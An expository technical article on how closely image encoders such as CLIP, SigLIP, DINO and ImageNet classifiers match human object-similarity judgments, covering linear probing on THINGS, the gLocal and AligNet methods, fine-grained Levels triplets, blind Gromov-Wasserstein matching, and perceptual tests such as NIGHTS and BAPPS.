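After a linear transformation fitted to human judgments, CLIP ViT-L/14 picks the same odd one out as a person in 60.64% of THINGS triplets, up from 46.71%. The new score is about 81% of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling. The fitting changes only a matrix that multiplies the output of the frozen image encoder. The same procedure raises VGG-16, a classifier, only from 52.09% to 55.86%, so it goes from five points ahead of CLIP on raw similarity to almost five points behind.

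### How researchers fit the matrix

Peterson and colleagues had already found that a transformation of this general kind improves the match between people and older networks. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues applied one version of it, which they call linear probing, to dozens of models. They multiply every embedding $x$ by a square matrix $W$ and take dot products of the results:

$$S_{ij} = (Wx_i)\cdot(Wx_j) = x_i^\top W^\top W\,x_j$$

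The dot products of a classifier's class scores have the same form, but $W$ comes from similarity judgments instead of category labels. Its diagonal entries reweight the embedding's dimensions, and its off-diagonal entries mix them.

The next step turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. The probability that pictures $a$ and $b$ are the most similar pair among $i$, $j$ and $k$ is

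$$p(\{a,b\}\mid\{i,j,k\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

In the invented example, the lizard is (1, 2, 0), the cat is (1, 0, 2) and the leaf is (0, 2, 0). The raw dot products are 4 for lizard and leaf, 1 for lizard and cat, and 0 for cat and leaf. People would choose lizard and cat, but the formula gives that pair a probability of only 5%, compared with 94% for lizard and leaf.

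Now let $W$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 3, 0.5 and 0.5. It triples the animacy feature and halves the features for leafy texture and living-room scene. The lizard becomes (3, 1, 0), the cat (3, 0, 1) and the leaf (0, 1, 0). The cosine between lizard and cat rises from 0.20 to 0.90 and the cosine between lizard and leaf falls from 0.89 to 0.32, so the leaf is now the odd one out.

The transformed dot products are 9, 1 and 0, which give the pair of lizard and cat a probability above 99.9%. That is too high if one person in five would answer differently. Halving every entry of $W$ leaves the cosines unchanged but divides the dot products by four, and the probability drops to 81%. The overall size of $W$ therefore determines how confident the predictions are, and the relative size of its entries determines which picture is predicted to be the odd one out.

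To find $W$, the researchers minimize

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\log p(\{a_s,b_s\}\mid\{i_s,j_s,k_s\}) + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

where $\{a_s,b_s\}$ is the pair that the participant left together in triplet $s$, and $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$. The second term is the regularization. It penalizes large entries, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. CLIP ViT-L/14's embedding has 768 numbers, so $W$ has 589,824 entries, which is more than the number of triplets available for fitting it. Without a penalty, $W$ could match accidents of the training data.

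A random split of the triplets would not reveal this kind of overfitting, because the same photographs would appear in both the training and the test triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues instead split the 1,854 objects, with two thirds for training and one third for testing, and kept only triplets whose three objects all fell on the same side. $W$ is therefore tested only on photographs that were not used to fit it. This discards two thirds of the 1.46 million judgments in the first THINGS release, leaving about 433,000 for training and 54,000 for testing.

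Before fitting, many classifiers matched human judgments better with their class scores than with their last hidden layer. After fitting, the hidden layer nearly always does better. This makes sense because class scores are a linear function of the hidden layer (leaving out the constants), so a matrix fitted to the hidden layer can reproduce any reweighting that the class scores provide.

### Scores after fitting

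| Model | Raw | Fitted | Share of range after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 52.78% | 59.92% | 78% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.71% | 60.64% | 81% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 43.20% | 61.53% | 83% |
| SigLIP So400m | 44.24% | 61.70% | 84% |
| ViT-G/14 classifier, 3 billion pictures | 53.94% | 61.18% | 82% |
| VGG-16 classifier | 52.09% | 55.86% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 classifier | 51.02% | 56.05% | 67% |
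| ViT-B classifier | 34.92% | 45.47% | 36% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 51.24% | 60.51% | 80% |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | 47.28% | 56.37% | 68% |

After fitting, the ten image-text models in the 2022 paper all score between 59.92% and 61.24%, although their training sets range from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Fitting also changes the correlation between these models' ImageNet accuracy and their agreement with people from negative to slightly positive.

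No classifier trained only on ImageNet comes close to 60%. The top models are CLIP and SigLIP, along with ViT-G/14, which was trained on labels, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, both within about a percentage point of the image-text models.

The weaker classifiers still differ after fitting. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. The one with 79% accuracy on ImageNet reached 56.04% after fitting, while the one with 82% accuracy reached only 50.74%. EfficientNets, another family of convolutional classifiers, mostly scored between 50% and 52%. The ViT-B classifier in the table did worst, at 45.47%, but a ViT-B trained on the full ImageNet reached 56.49%. A classifier's fitted score therefore depends a good deal on how it was trained.

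The best fitted models still fall about five points short of the noise ceiling. Part of that gap may be impossible for any practical method to close. VICE, the statistical model of human choices that Muttenthaler and colleagues used to identify the triplets people answer consistently, gives each object a vector fitted directly to people's answers. It reaches about 64%, even though it doesn't have to work from pictures. The fitted encoders come within two to four points of VICE on a harder test, one that can't be run on VICE because it can only make predictions about objects in its training triplets.

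The rows for SigLIP, DINOv2 and the ViT-B classifier come from the group's 2024 paper, which uses a variant called uncertainty distillation. Linear probing fits $W$ to single answers, so it treats a triplet on which people disagree as being as clear-cut as any other. Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced each answer with probabilities estimated by VICE. If VICE predicts that 70% of people would reject the leaf, 20% the cat and 10% the lizard, $W$ is fitted to reproduce those three probabilities.

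This variant may inflate the scores slightly. In the 2022 paper, the researchers also fitted a regression that predicts VICE's dimensions from each model's embeddings. Its accuracies correlated with those of linear probing at 0.98 but were a little higher. The researchers suspected this was because VICE had learned from triplets containing the test objects, which gave the regression indirect access to them. The same could be true of uncertainty distillation, so SigLIP's lead of less than a point over CLIP means little.

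### Transfer to other pictures and tasks

A matrix fitted to THINGS could still reflect quirks of that dataset, such as its style of photograph or the odd-one-out task. To check this, the researchers applied the matrices learned on THINGS to the other human datasets without refitting them. The table gives rank correlations with human similarity judgments before and after the transformation. The CLIP rows come from the 2023 paper by Muttenthaler and colleagues and the others from the 2024 paper, whose Peterson figures cover only the mixed set of photographs.

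| Model | Cichy | King | Peterson |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.557 → 0.721 | 0.386 → 0.650 | 0.364 → 0.701 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.363 → 0.732 | 0.355 → 0.638 | 0.260 → 0.688 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 0.277 → 0.735 | 0.332 → 0.595 | 0.386 → 0.703 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.492 → 0.710 | – | 0.479 → 0.653 |
| ViT-B classifier | 0.056 → 0.225 | 0.046 → 0.204 | 0.092 → 0.278 |

The linear transformation doubles CLIP ViT-L/14's correlation with the Cichy arrangements, raising the shared variance from 13% to 54%. The people, pictures and task all differed from those in THINGS. A matrix that fit only patterns specific to the odd-one-out task would be unlikely to help this much with both arrangements and ratings.

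Like THINGS, these datasets consist mostly of pairs of different kinds of object. The transfer is good evidence that $W$ captures how people relate broad categories, but weaker evidence about finer distinctions. On Peterson's single-category sets, SigLIP's average correlation rises only from 0.329 to 0.430.

### What the matrix destroys, and how gLocal preserves it

The linear transformation that best matches human similarity judgments is a poor replacement for CLIP's original embedding. In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues applied this transformation, which they call the naive transform, to CLIP ViT-L/14's embeddings of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Only 12.2% of the images kept the same nearest neighbour.

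This happens because random THINGS triplets seldom contain two animals, so preserving the differences between animals does little to improve the fit to the training data, and the penalty on $\lVert W\rVert^2$ pushes entries that don't improve the fit enough towards zero. In the lizard example, a diagonal matrix with entries 3, 0 and 0 would give the right answer with a smaller penalty than the matrix above, but it would map the lizard and the cat to the same vector, (3, 0, 0).

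The naive transform nearly erased some of the distances between CLIP's image embeddings. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the THINGS pictures of an otter and a warthog fell from 0.305 in the raw embedding to 0.006, and the distance between curry and scrambled egg fell from 0.303 to 0.005. When the researchers looked at which pictures ended up as neighbours, the transform seemed to have kept meaning and discarded everything else, including pose, colour and the number of objects.

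The loss of detail makes the transformed embeddings less useful for classification. In one test, a simple classifier trained on five labeled pictures per class averaged 67.71% accuracy over six datasets with CLIP ViT-L/14's raw embeddings and 47.62% with the naively transformed ones.

The first remedy changes the penalty to pull $W$ towards a multiple of the identity matrix, $cI$, instead of towards zero. Multiplying by $cI$ would rescale the whole embedding and leave every cosine unchanged. With this penalty, any direction that the human data doesn't constrain keeps its original weight. This change alone raises the share of preserved nearest neighbours from 12.2% to 73.7%.

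The gLocal transform (short for "global-local") adds a second safeguard. For every picture $i$ in a large set of ImageNet pictures, the researchers apply a softmax to its cosines with all the others. This gives a set of probabilities $q_{ij}$ that are highest for its closest neighbours. They do the same after the transformation to get $r_{ij}$, and add a loss that is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match:

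$$L_{\text{local}} = -\frac{1}{m^2-m}\sum_{i\neq j} q_{ij}\log r_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the number of pictures. With $L_{\text{global}}$ for the odd-one-out loss, the full objective is

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{local}} + \lambda\min_c\lVert W - cI\rVert^2$$

The local loss needs no human judgments because its targets come from CLIP's own embedding. A small weight on this loss, $\alpha = 0.1$, gave the best agreement with people for both of OpenAI's CLIP models in the study.

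gLocal preserves the nearest neighbour of 76.3% of the pictures and gives up almost nothing in return. CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 60.05% on THINGS with gLocal and 60.13% with the naive transform, and its correlation with the Cichy arrangements is 0.732 with either. Accuracy on the five-picture test rises to 69.91%, which is two points above the raw embeddings. The otter and the warthog stay distinct, at a distance of 0.382.

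The researchers compared the embeddings separately in the 10 directions in which they vary most and in the remaining 758. The gLocal embedding resembled the naive one in the top 10 but was closer to raw CLIP in the other 758. Most of the gain in agreement with people therefore seems to come from rearranging a few broad distinctions, while the rest of the embedding can stay roughly as it was.

On tests of whether a picture belongs to a given class, gLocal improved nearly all of the results for CLIP models but lowered most of those for four ImageNet classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-16 and two ResNets). Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that the transform can help only if the embedding already captures the concepts people use to organize objects, and that ImageNet training may not provide those concepts.

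### Does the matrix reveal human structure or add it?

The agreement after fitting comes partly from CLIP and partly from $W$, which is fitted to people's judgments. $W$ can't separate two pictures that have the same embedding $x$, because $Wx$ is then the same for both, so the distinctions have to come from CLIP. People's judgments, through $W$, set how much each distinction counts, like the 3 for the animacy feature in the lizard example.

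"Recovering" human similarity from a frozen encoder means only that the embedding contains the features people rely on, in a form that weighted sums can extract. The raw scores show that CLIP's own cosines don't weight those features as people do.

Even this modest claim would be meaningless if the procedure worked equally well on any set of numbers. Splitting the data by objects helps rule this out. If we replaced every photograph's CLIP embedding with a random vector, $W$ could still fit many of the training triplets, because it has almost 600,000 adjustable entries. But it would do no better than guessing on new objects, because their vectors would be unrelated to what the photographs show. CLIP's 60.64% on new objects has to draw on regularities that the encoder found in the pictures.

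The ViT-B classifier and SigLIP's ViT-B have the same architecture, and the researchers fitted both to the same human judgments with the same method. The classifier reached 45.47% and SigLIP reached 61.53%, so the 16-point gap must come from the frozen features. The transfer results support this, since the classifier's correlation with the King arrangements reached only 0.204.

The classifier may still have the information, since its embedding could contain the relevant features in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Muttenthaler and colleagues tried only linear transformations in 2022 and acknowledged that simple non-linear ones might do better. But a more flexible method would strengthen the skeptic's case, because it could build new features out of the old ones instead of reweighting them.

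The 2023 paper also reports a control with deliberately wrong judgments. For every triplet, the researchers replaced the participant's answer with one of the other two pictures, chosen at random. If a person had rejected the leaf, for example, the new answer was the lizard or the cat. They then fitted gLocal as before. The resulting embeddings did slightly worse than raw CLIP on the practical tests and much worse than those fitted to real judgments.

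So the practical gains depend on people's answers, not on the extra round of fitting or the local loss. But this control does little to settle whether $W$ reveals human structure already in CLIP's embedding or adds it. If anything, it supports the skeptical view, because it shows that human answers supply something raw CLIP lacks. A more relevant control would fit $W$ to a consistent but non-human way of grouping objects, such as by dominant colour, and test it on new objects. If CLIP's embedding supported that grouping just as well, a high fitted score would show that the embedding is rich, not that it is especially human.

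Using fitted scores to rank models raises a related problem. The subtitle of *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) refers to cases in which "the Best-Fitting Model Isn't the Right One". The paper uses the same kind of matrix on THINGS, but with simulated answers from known models instead of people's answers. The simulated answers are about as variable as human ones, with a ceiling of 67.8%. Because their source is known, such a simulation can show whether the model that fits best is the one that produced them.

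The fitted scores of CLIP ViT-L/14 (60.64%), DINOv2 (60.51%) and the ViT-G/14 classifier (61.18%) are too close to show which of the three represents objects most like people do. A flexible matrix can bring quite different embeddings to nearly the same score. The 16-point gap between SigLIP and the ViT-B classifier is much harder to dismiss.

### Retraining the whole network

AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, changes the network's weights instead of keeping the encoder frozen. Human judgments cover too few images to do this directly. The 4.70 million THINGS judgments cover only 1,854 photographs, while a ViT-B has tens of millions of weights. When the researchers retrained networks directly on these judgments, the networks overfitted, and in almost all cases they became worse at classifying ImageNet pictures from one example per class.

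AligNet gets around this by using a fitted encoder in place of people. The teacher, SigLIP So400m with its matrix $W$, agrees with people on 61.7% of THINGS triplets. It assigns probabilities to the three possible answers for each of ten million triplets of ImageNet pictures, drawn from clusters as in the control experiment with unadjusted SigLIP. The researchers then train other networks, the students, to reproduce those probabilities, adjusting all their weights with a penalty for moving far from the original values.

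| Student | Raw | Frozen, with fitted matrix | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B classifier | 34.92% | 45.47% | 60.45% |
| ViT-L classifier | 34.84% | 44.40% | 60.75% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 51.24% | 60.51% | 62.13% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 43.20% | 61.53% | 62.54% |

When their weights are free to change, SigLIP and DINOv2 gain only one or two points over the fitted matrix, which suggests that a linear transformation had already extracted most of the human-like structure in their embeddings. The ViT classifiers gain 15 or 16 points, so they can learn a human-like arrangement, and their architecture was not what limited their earlier scores.

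About half of the ViT-B classifier's total gain doesn't depend on human judgments. Copying unadjusted SigLIP raised its score to 47.47%, and using a teacher fitted to human judgments added the remaining 13 points. For SigLIP's ViT-B, the unadjusted teacher accounted for only 3 of the 19 points gained.

The researchers also compared the two retrained versions of the ViT-B classifier directly. They picked the 200 pairs of pictures on which the versions disagreed most, each pair from a single ImageNet category, and asked 49 people to rate how similar in meaning the pictures in each pair were. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the version trained by the human-fitted teacher and at −0.12 with those from the other version. These pairs were extreme cases, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

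AligNet also raised the students' accuracy with one labeled example per class in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Their accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, rose by up to 9.5 points. Students that copied a teacher that had not been adjusted to human judgments got much of the same improvement with few examples. SigLIP 2 gained less than SigLIP, and its results on the robustness tests barely changed or got worse.

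After this kind of training, a high score is no longer evidence about what the original network contained. The researchers also trained a ViT-B on the AligNet triplets alone, starting from random weights and so with no earlier knowledge of objects. It agreed with people on THINGS almost as well as the pretrained students did. But it was much worse at recognizing objects, with about 27% accuracy on ImageNet from one example per class, compared with 56% for SigLIP's ViT-B.

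## Does the agreement hold for fine distinctions and visual appearance?

People and fitted image-text encoders agree mostly on broad categories. After the linear transformation, SigLIP's ViT-B picks the same odd one out as most people in 68% of triplets that show three unrelated things, but in only 58% of triplets that show three examples of the same thing. DINOv1, a 2021 model from Meta that learned from ImageNet pictures without labels or captions, does better than SigLIP on these finer distinctions. It also agrees with people more often than CLIP does about which of two pictures looks more like a third.

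### Broad categories and members of one category

THINGS judgments cover one photograph per object, so they can't show how people compare two photographs of the same kind of thing. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a dataset called Levels that includes such comparisons. They showed ImageNet photographs to 473 people, who picked the odd one out in three kinds of triplet. A coarse-grained triplet has photographs from three different categories, such as a lizard, a teapot and a leaf. A fine-grained triplet has three photographs from one category, such as three lizards. A class-boundary triplet has two photographs from one category and one from another, such as two lizards and a teapot. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds or birds, so the researchers grouped the classes into 717 broader ones and sampled evenly from those.

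Five people answered each triplet, and a model's score is the share of triplets on which it gives the majority answer. To measure human agreement, the researchers checked how often each person's answer matched the majority of the other four. They matched 61.92% of the time on coarse-grained triplets, 65.92% on fine-grained ones and 89.21% on class-boundary ones.

The paper calls these figures noise ceilings, but a model can exceed them. Suppose three of the five people reject the leaf, one rejects the lizard and one rejects the cat. The first three each agree with the most common answer among the others and the last two don't, so human agreement is 60%. A model that rejects the leaf matches the most common answer and scores 100%. On THINGS, researchers compare a model with individual answers instead, so percentages on Levels and THINGS don't mean the same thing.

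The table gives each model's score before and after the linear transformation fitted to THINGS. The two convolutional classifiers have only a raw score.

| Model | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.88% → 68.17% | 53.44% → 57.71% | 81.96% → 91.32% |
| SigLIP So400m | 50.24% → 68.03% | 57.27% → 58.86% | 90.42% → 93.11% |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | 52.44% → 57.82% | 62.92% → 60.91% | 90.09% → 88.84% |
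| DINOv2 ViT-B | 57.38% → 66.09% | 57.72% → 55.72% | 89.74% → 90.13% |
| ViT-B classifier | 36.10% → 40.96% | 46.04% → 42.66% | 88.73% → 93.31% |
| ViT-L classifier | 35.45% → 41.84% | 40.75% → 39.34% | 93.67% → 93.31% |
| ResNet-50 classifier | 46.46% | 49.98% | 91.90% |
| VGG-16 classifier | 40.18% | 49.95% | 64.58% |
| Agreement among people | 61.92% | 65.92% | 89.21% |

Before fitting, both DINO models match human judgments more closely than either SigLIP model does, on both coarse-grained and fine-grained triplets. SigLIP's ViT-B only ties with the ResNet-50 classifier on coarse-grained triplets, but both SigLIP models beat every classifier in the table on fine-grained ones.

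The transformation adds 21 points to SigLIP ViT-B's coarse-grained score but only 4 to its fine-grained score. Both DINO models lose about two points on fine-grained triplets. These results are expected from a matrix fitted to THINGS. The penalty that keeps the matrix close to a multiple of the identity probably stops the fine-grained scores from falling further.

The classifiers show the sharpest contrast between levels. The ViT-L classifier has the highest raw score on class-boundary triplets and the lowest on fine-grained ones. A plausible reason is that the classification loss trains a network to separate lizards from teapots but not to preserve the differences between two lizards. Among these three classifiers, the fine-grained score falls as the network grows, and the smaller ViT-S scores 51.30%. Their high class-boundary scores are less impressive because the networks were trained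 on the same ImageNet classes that define those triplets.

VGG-16 was one of the better models on THINGS before fitting, but it reaches only 40.18% on coarse-grained Levels triplets, so its strong result on THINGS doesn't carry over to every test of broad categories. Its THINGS score came from cosines and the better of two layers, whereas the Levels scores use dot products. The photographs also differ, so it is unclear which change lowered its score most.

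Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) gave a simpler account of the same kind of data in a conference abstract, *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments*. They tested two models of each type and also applied the gLocal transform to them. They reported that image-text models agree best with people on coarse-grained triplets, and self-supervised models on fine-grained and class-boundary ones.

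The fuller results support only part of this. SigLIP leads on coarse-grained triplets after fitting, but before fitting DINOv2 is 7 points ahead of the better SigLIP model. On fine-grained triplets, DINOv1 leads both before and after fitting, but DINOv2 is level with the larger SigLIP model before fitting and 3 points behind it afterwards. The claim that self-supervised models are best at fine distinctions therefore depends heavily on DINOv1. DINOv1 was trained on ImageNet, the source of the Levels photographs, but the classifiers were too, so familiarity with the pictures can't fully explain its lead. On class-boundary triplets, self-supervised models have no advantage.

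Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether models are uncertain about the triplets that people find hard. They used people's response times as a sign of difficulty, and measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly its three similarities divided the probability among the possible answers. Before any adjustment, the correlations between response time and model uncertainty ran from about 0 to 0.18 on coarse-grained triplets and from 0.05 to 0.16 on fine-grained ones, and reached 0.43 on class-boundary triplets. So even when an unaltered encoder gives the majority's answer, its similarities are a poor guide to how hard people found the choice. Retraining with AligNet raised the coarse-grained correlations to around 0.5.

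The single-category ratings that Peterson and colleagues collected test distinctions of an intermediate size. Two animals of different species are more alike than a lizard and a teapot, but less alike than two lizards. Averaged over the five categories, the rank correlations with people's ratings are:

| Model | Raw | Fitted to THINGS | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B | 0.329 | 0.430 | 0.484 |
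| DINOv1 ViT-B | 0.474 | 0.426 | 0.475 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.462 | 0.452 | 0.524 |
| ViT-B classifier | 0.234 | 0.237 | 0.449 |

Before fitting, DINOv1 ranks first, SigLIP well behind, and the ViT-B classifier last, as on the fine-grained Levels triplets. Fitting brings SigLIP level with DINOv1 but not ahead of DINOv2. SigLIP's fitted similarities share about 49% of their variance with people's ratings on the mixed set of photographs, but only about 18% within a category. Part of that drop would occur even if the model were equally good at both, because similarities within a category span a narrower range, so noise in the ratings has a larger effect.

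The adjustments helped with animals and automobiles but made no clear difference for fruits, furniture and vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect this is because animals and vehicles are more common in THINGS. If they are right, SigLIP's modest scores within categories reflect the judgments used for fitting as much as the encoder. In that case, a matrix fitted to comparisons of fruit might do better on fruit.

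### Matching individual objects without their names

Takahashi and colleagues used a stricter test of detail, in which the objects in a model's table of distances are unnamed. If the model's similarity structure matches the human one closely enough, it should be possible to work out which row is the lizard just from its distances to the other objects.

For example, suppose people judge the distance between lizard and cat to be 0.20, between lizard and leaf 0.70, and between cat and leaf 0.90. An encoder represents three unnamed objects, with distances of 0.25 between X and Y, 0.65 between X and Z, and 0.85 between Y and Z. If X is the lizard, Y the cat and Z the leaf, every distance is off by 0.05, and the squared errors add up to 0.0075. If we swap the lizard and the cat, the errors are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, and their squares add up to 0.0875. The first matching, which is the correct one,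 has the smaller total error.

The general method, called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, lets an object be divided among several candidates. Write $D_{ij}$ for the human distance between objects $i$ and $j$, $D'_{kl}$ for the model's distance between its unnamed objects $k$ and $l$, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ for the amount of human object $i$ assigned to model object $k$. Every object on either side has the same total amount. The method looks for the assignment that minimizes

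$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

A term in this sum is large when the method matches two objects that are close in the human data to two that are far apart in the model, or the reverse. There are too many possible assignments of 1,854 objects to check them all, so the algorithm starts from a random one and improves it until it finds no further improvement. Takahashi and colleagues ran it 500 times per model, with different starting points and different values of a smoothing term, and kept the solution with the lowest total mismatch. The matching rate is the share of objects whose largest portion went to the same object in the model. Guessing would match about one object in 1,854 correctly, or 0.05%.

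A CLIP ViT-B trained on the DataComp collection of captioned pictures matched 26.2% of the objects (about 486). When it missed, it often chose an object with a similar meaning. Two other CLIP models reached about 20%, and some networks trained on labels, such as a ResNet-101 classifier, reached about 10%. None of the self-supervised models did better than chance, and the ResNet-50 version of SimCLR matched no objects. These gaps are much wider than those Takahashi and colleagues found when they correlated the same tables with the names left on.

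However, many of the CLIP models fell to chance in the lowest-mismatch solution, as did most of the classifiers. The three successful CLIP models that Takahashi and colleagues name were trained on Conceptual 12M, a collection of 12 million captioned pictures, and on the medium and large versions of DataComp. They do not include OpenAI's CLIP models or any model trained on the largest version of DataComp.

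A failure here could mean that the encoder's structure differs from the human one, or only that the search got stuck. Takahashi and colleagues therefore also looked at the solution with the most correct matches out of the 500. By this measure, most models trained on captions or labels reached around 10%, while the best self-supervised model, Meta's SEER, reached 1.46%. Choosing a solution this way requires knowing the right answers, so the match is no longer blind. But 10% is far above what the researchers got when they applied the same selection to random assignments.

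With both ways of choosing a solution, models trained on captions or labels match individual objects better than these self-supervised models do. CLIP's lead over classifiers comes from a few CLIP models and mostly disappears in the second comparison. Errors in the estimated table of human similarities also limit how many objects any model could match.

The results are similar if a match only has to land in the right one of 20 broad categories to count as correct. The best CLIP models reached about 50% and some classifiers over 40%, with chance at around 15%. In the solutions with the most correct matches, SimCLR and SEER got about 25%, while the masked autoencoder stayed at chance. Yet when Takahashi and colleagues clustered each model's embeddings, the clusters from SimCLR and SEER corresponded to the human categories about as well as those from the classifiers. These models seem to group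 animals with animals and tools with tools, but their arrangement of the groups relative to one another doesn't seem to resemble the human one closely enough for a blind match.

This also helps reconcile the result with DINOv1's lead on Levels. Takahashi and colleagues tested SimCLR, SEER and a masked autoencoder, not DINO. More importantly, "fine-grained" means different things in the two tests. Blind matching uses one picture per object and depends on the layout of all 1,854 objects, while a fine-grained Levels triplet depends only on three pictures of the same kind of thing. An encoder could compare three lizards much as people do and still put lizards in the wrong place relative to furniture.

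### Which of two pictures looks more like a third?

Three pictures of lizards can differ in species or age, but also in pose, colour, viewpoint and background. Researchers test appearance more directly with two-choice tests, in which a participant sees a reference picture and two variants and chooses the variant more similar to the reference. The model's choice is the variant whose embedding has the smaller cosine distance to that of the reference. Random guessing would match the participant's choice 50% of the time.

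Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, built the best-known test of this kind, a dataset called NIGHTS. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make all three pictures in a triplet from the same short prompt naming one category. The pictures therefore show the same kind of thing but vary in features such as pose, layout, colour, shape and the number of items. Over ten rounds of voting, they narrowed 100,000 triplets to the 20,019 that had at least six votes, all for the same variant.

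Because every vote was unanimous, a perfect model could score close to 100%, unlike on THINGS. But requiring unanimity leaves out all the cases where people disagreed. As a check, Fu and colleagues ran a second experiment in which pictures appeared for half a second and people said whether two of them were identical. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, which suggests that the choices reflect quick perception and not only deliberate reasoning.

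The table shows scores on NIGHTS and on two collections of distorted photographs, TID2013 and KADID-10k. For CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open-source reimplementation of CLIP), DINOv1 and the masked autoencoder, the NIGHTS score is for the best version tested. The last two columns are rank correlations with people's ratings.

| Measure | NIGHTS | TID2013 | KADID-10k |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.1% | – | – |
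| OpenCLIP | 87.6% | 0.764 | 0.841 |
| DINOv1 | 90.1% | 0.722 | 0.753 |
| Masked autoencoder | 83.5% | – | – |
| LPIPS (uses AlexNet) | 70.7% | 0.838 | 0.883 |
| DISTS (uses VGG-16) | 86.0% | 0.794 | 0.867 |
| SSIM (no neural network) | 57.3% | 0.720 | 0.724 |
| FSIM (no neural network) | – | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.814 | 0.868 |

The frozen CLIP models score between 81.8% and 83.1% on NIGHTS with their final image embeddings. DINOv1 gets 90.1%, so it makes about 40% fewer errors than the best CLIP model.

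Fu and colleagues did not score an ordinary classifier's features on NIGHTS, so their results don't give a clean comparison between CLIP and a classifier. The nearest substitutes are the image-similarity measures LPIPS, which adapts features from the AlexNet classifier, and DISTS, which adapts features from VGG-16. CLIP scores higher than LPIPS but lower than DISTS. VGG-16's features can therefore match people's judgments of appearance better than CLIP's final embedding does when they are suitably combined, though they might not on their own. OpenCLIP beats CLIP by 4.5 points with the same type of network, a bigger gap than the one between CLIP and DISTS, so the way an image-text encoder is trained evidently matters a good deal.

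Fitting to human judgments helps less here than on THINGS when the encoder stays frozen. Fu and colleagues trained a small network on top of CLIP's embedding using about 16,000 NIGHTS triplets, which raised CLIP's score from 83.1% to 87.3%. When they instead made small adjustments inside the encoder, training under 1% as many parameters as the encoder has, the score rose to 93.9%. On THINGS, retraining SigLIP's whole encoder raised its score only one point more than fitting a matrix to its output did.

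This difference suggests that CLIP's final embedding keeps most of the information people use to compare kinds of object. It also suggests that some of the information they use to compare appearances is available earlier in the network but is lost or hard to extract in the final embedding. A different network on top of the embedding, or more training data, might recover more of it. The DreamSim measure combines CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINOv1 with such internal adjustments and reaches 96.2%.

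Training on NIGHTS made the models agree with people more on distorted patches and less on THINGS, where CLIP and OpenCLIP had been the best of these models before that training. Fu and colleagues interpret this trade-off as evidence that people making automatic judgments attend more to how things look than to what they are. But all three pictures in a NIGHTS triplet show the same category by design, so people can't use category to choose between them. The trade-off is better evidence that the two tasks depend on different features.

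Colour is one of the features that OpenCLIP tends to neglect. Fu and colleagues took 10,000 random triplets of everyday photographs and measured how often each model or metric agreed with a simple comparison of overall colour about which of two pictures was more like the third. OpenCLIP agreed 54.1% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, while LPIPS agreed 65.3% of the time. Neglecting colour can be useful when searching for photographs with a sketch. In the researchers' searches, OpenCLIP tended to find the subject of the sketch, whereas DINOv1 and LPIPS often returned photographs with white or grey backgrounds.

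Another way to change the encoder is adversarial training, which makes a network resist small pixel changes designed to mislead it. In one method, FARE, the encoder learns to give an altered picture nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean picture. This requires no captions or human similarity judgments. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) concludes that such training can improve CLIP as a measure of perceived similarity, which is further evidence that the network can capture appearance better than the original embedding does.

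### Blur, noise and other distortions

Two-choice tests can also use distorted copies of the same picture, so that the content doesn't change. The BAPPS dataset does this with patches of 64 by 64 pixels. Some distortions are traditional, such as blur and noise, and others come from neural networks or from programs that sharpen, colour or enlarge pictures. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the human ceiling on BAPPS as 83%.

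Muttenthaler and colleagues tested ViT-B versions of SigLIP, a classifier and both DINO models on these patches. They followed the original BAPPS study in using early layers, in this case the first five of twelve, instead of the final embedding.

| Model | Distortions by neural networks | Traditional distortions | Average over six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B | 84.3% | 59.4% | 64.5% |
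| ViT-B classifier | 84.9% | 59.3% | 65.0% |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | 85.2% | 60.3% | 65.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 82.8% | 61.4% | 64.2% |

The SigLIP model and the classifier differ by less than a point in average score, although the same two models were far apart on THINGS. So whatever makes SigLIP's similarity structure more human-like than the classifier's has little effect on how the early layers respond to distortion. AligNet also barely changed these scores, which is unsurprising because it trains the network's output.

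Fu and colleagues found that the models' final layers do differ on BAPPS, where the masked autoencoder matched human judgments better than CLIP, OpenCLIP or DINOv1 did. This is nearly the reverse of Takahashi and colleagues' ranking on THINGS objects, where a masked autoencoder came last among the trained networks. Training a model to predict pixels favours keeping information about small changes in colour and texture that don't affect what a picture shows.

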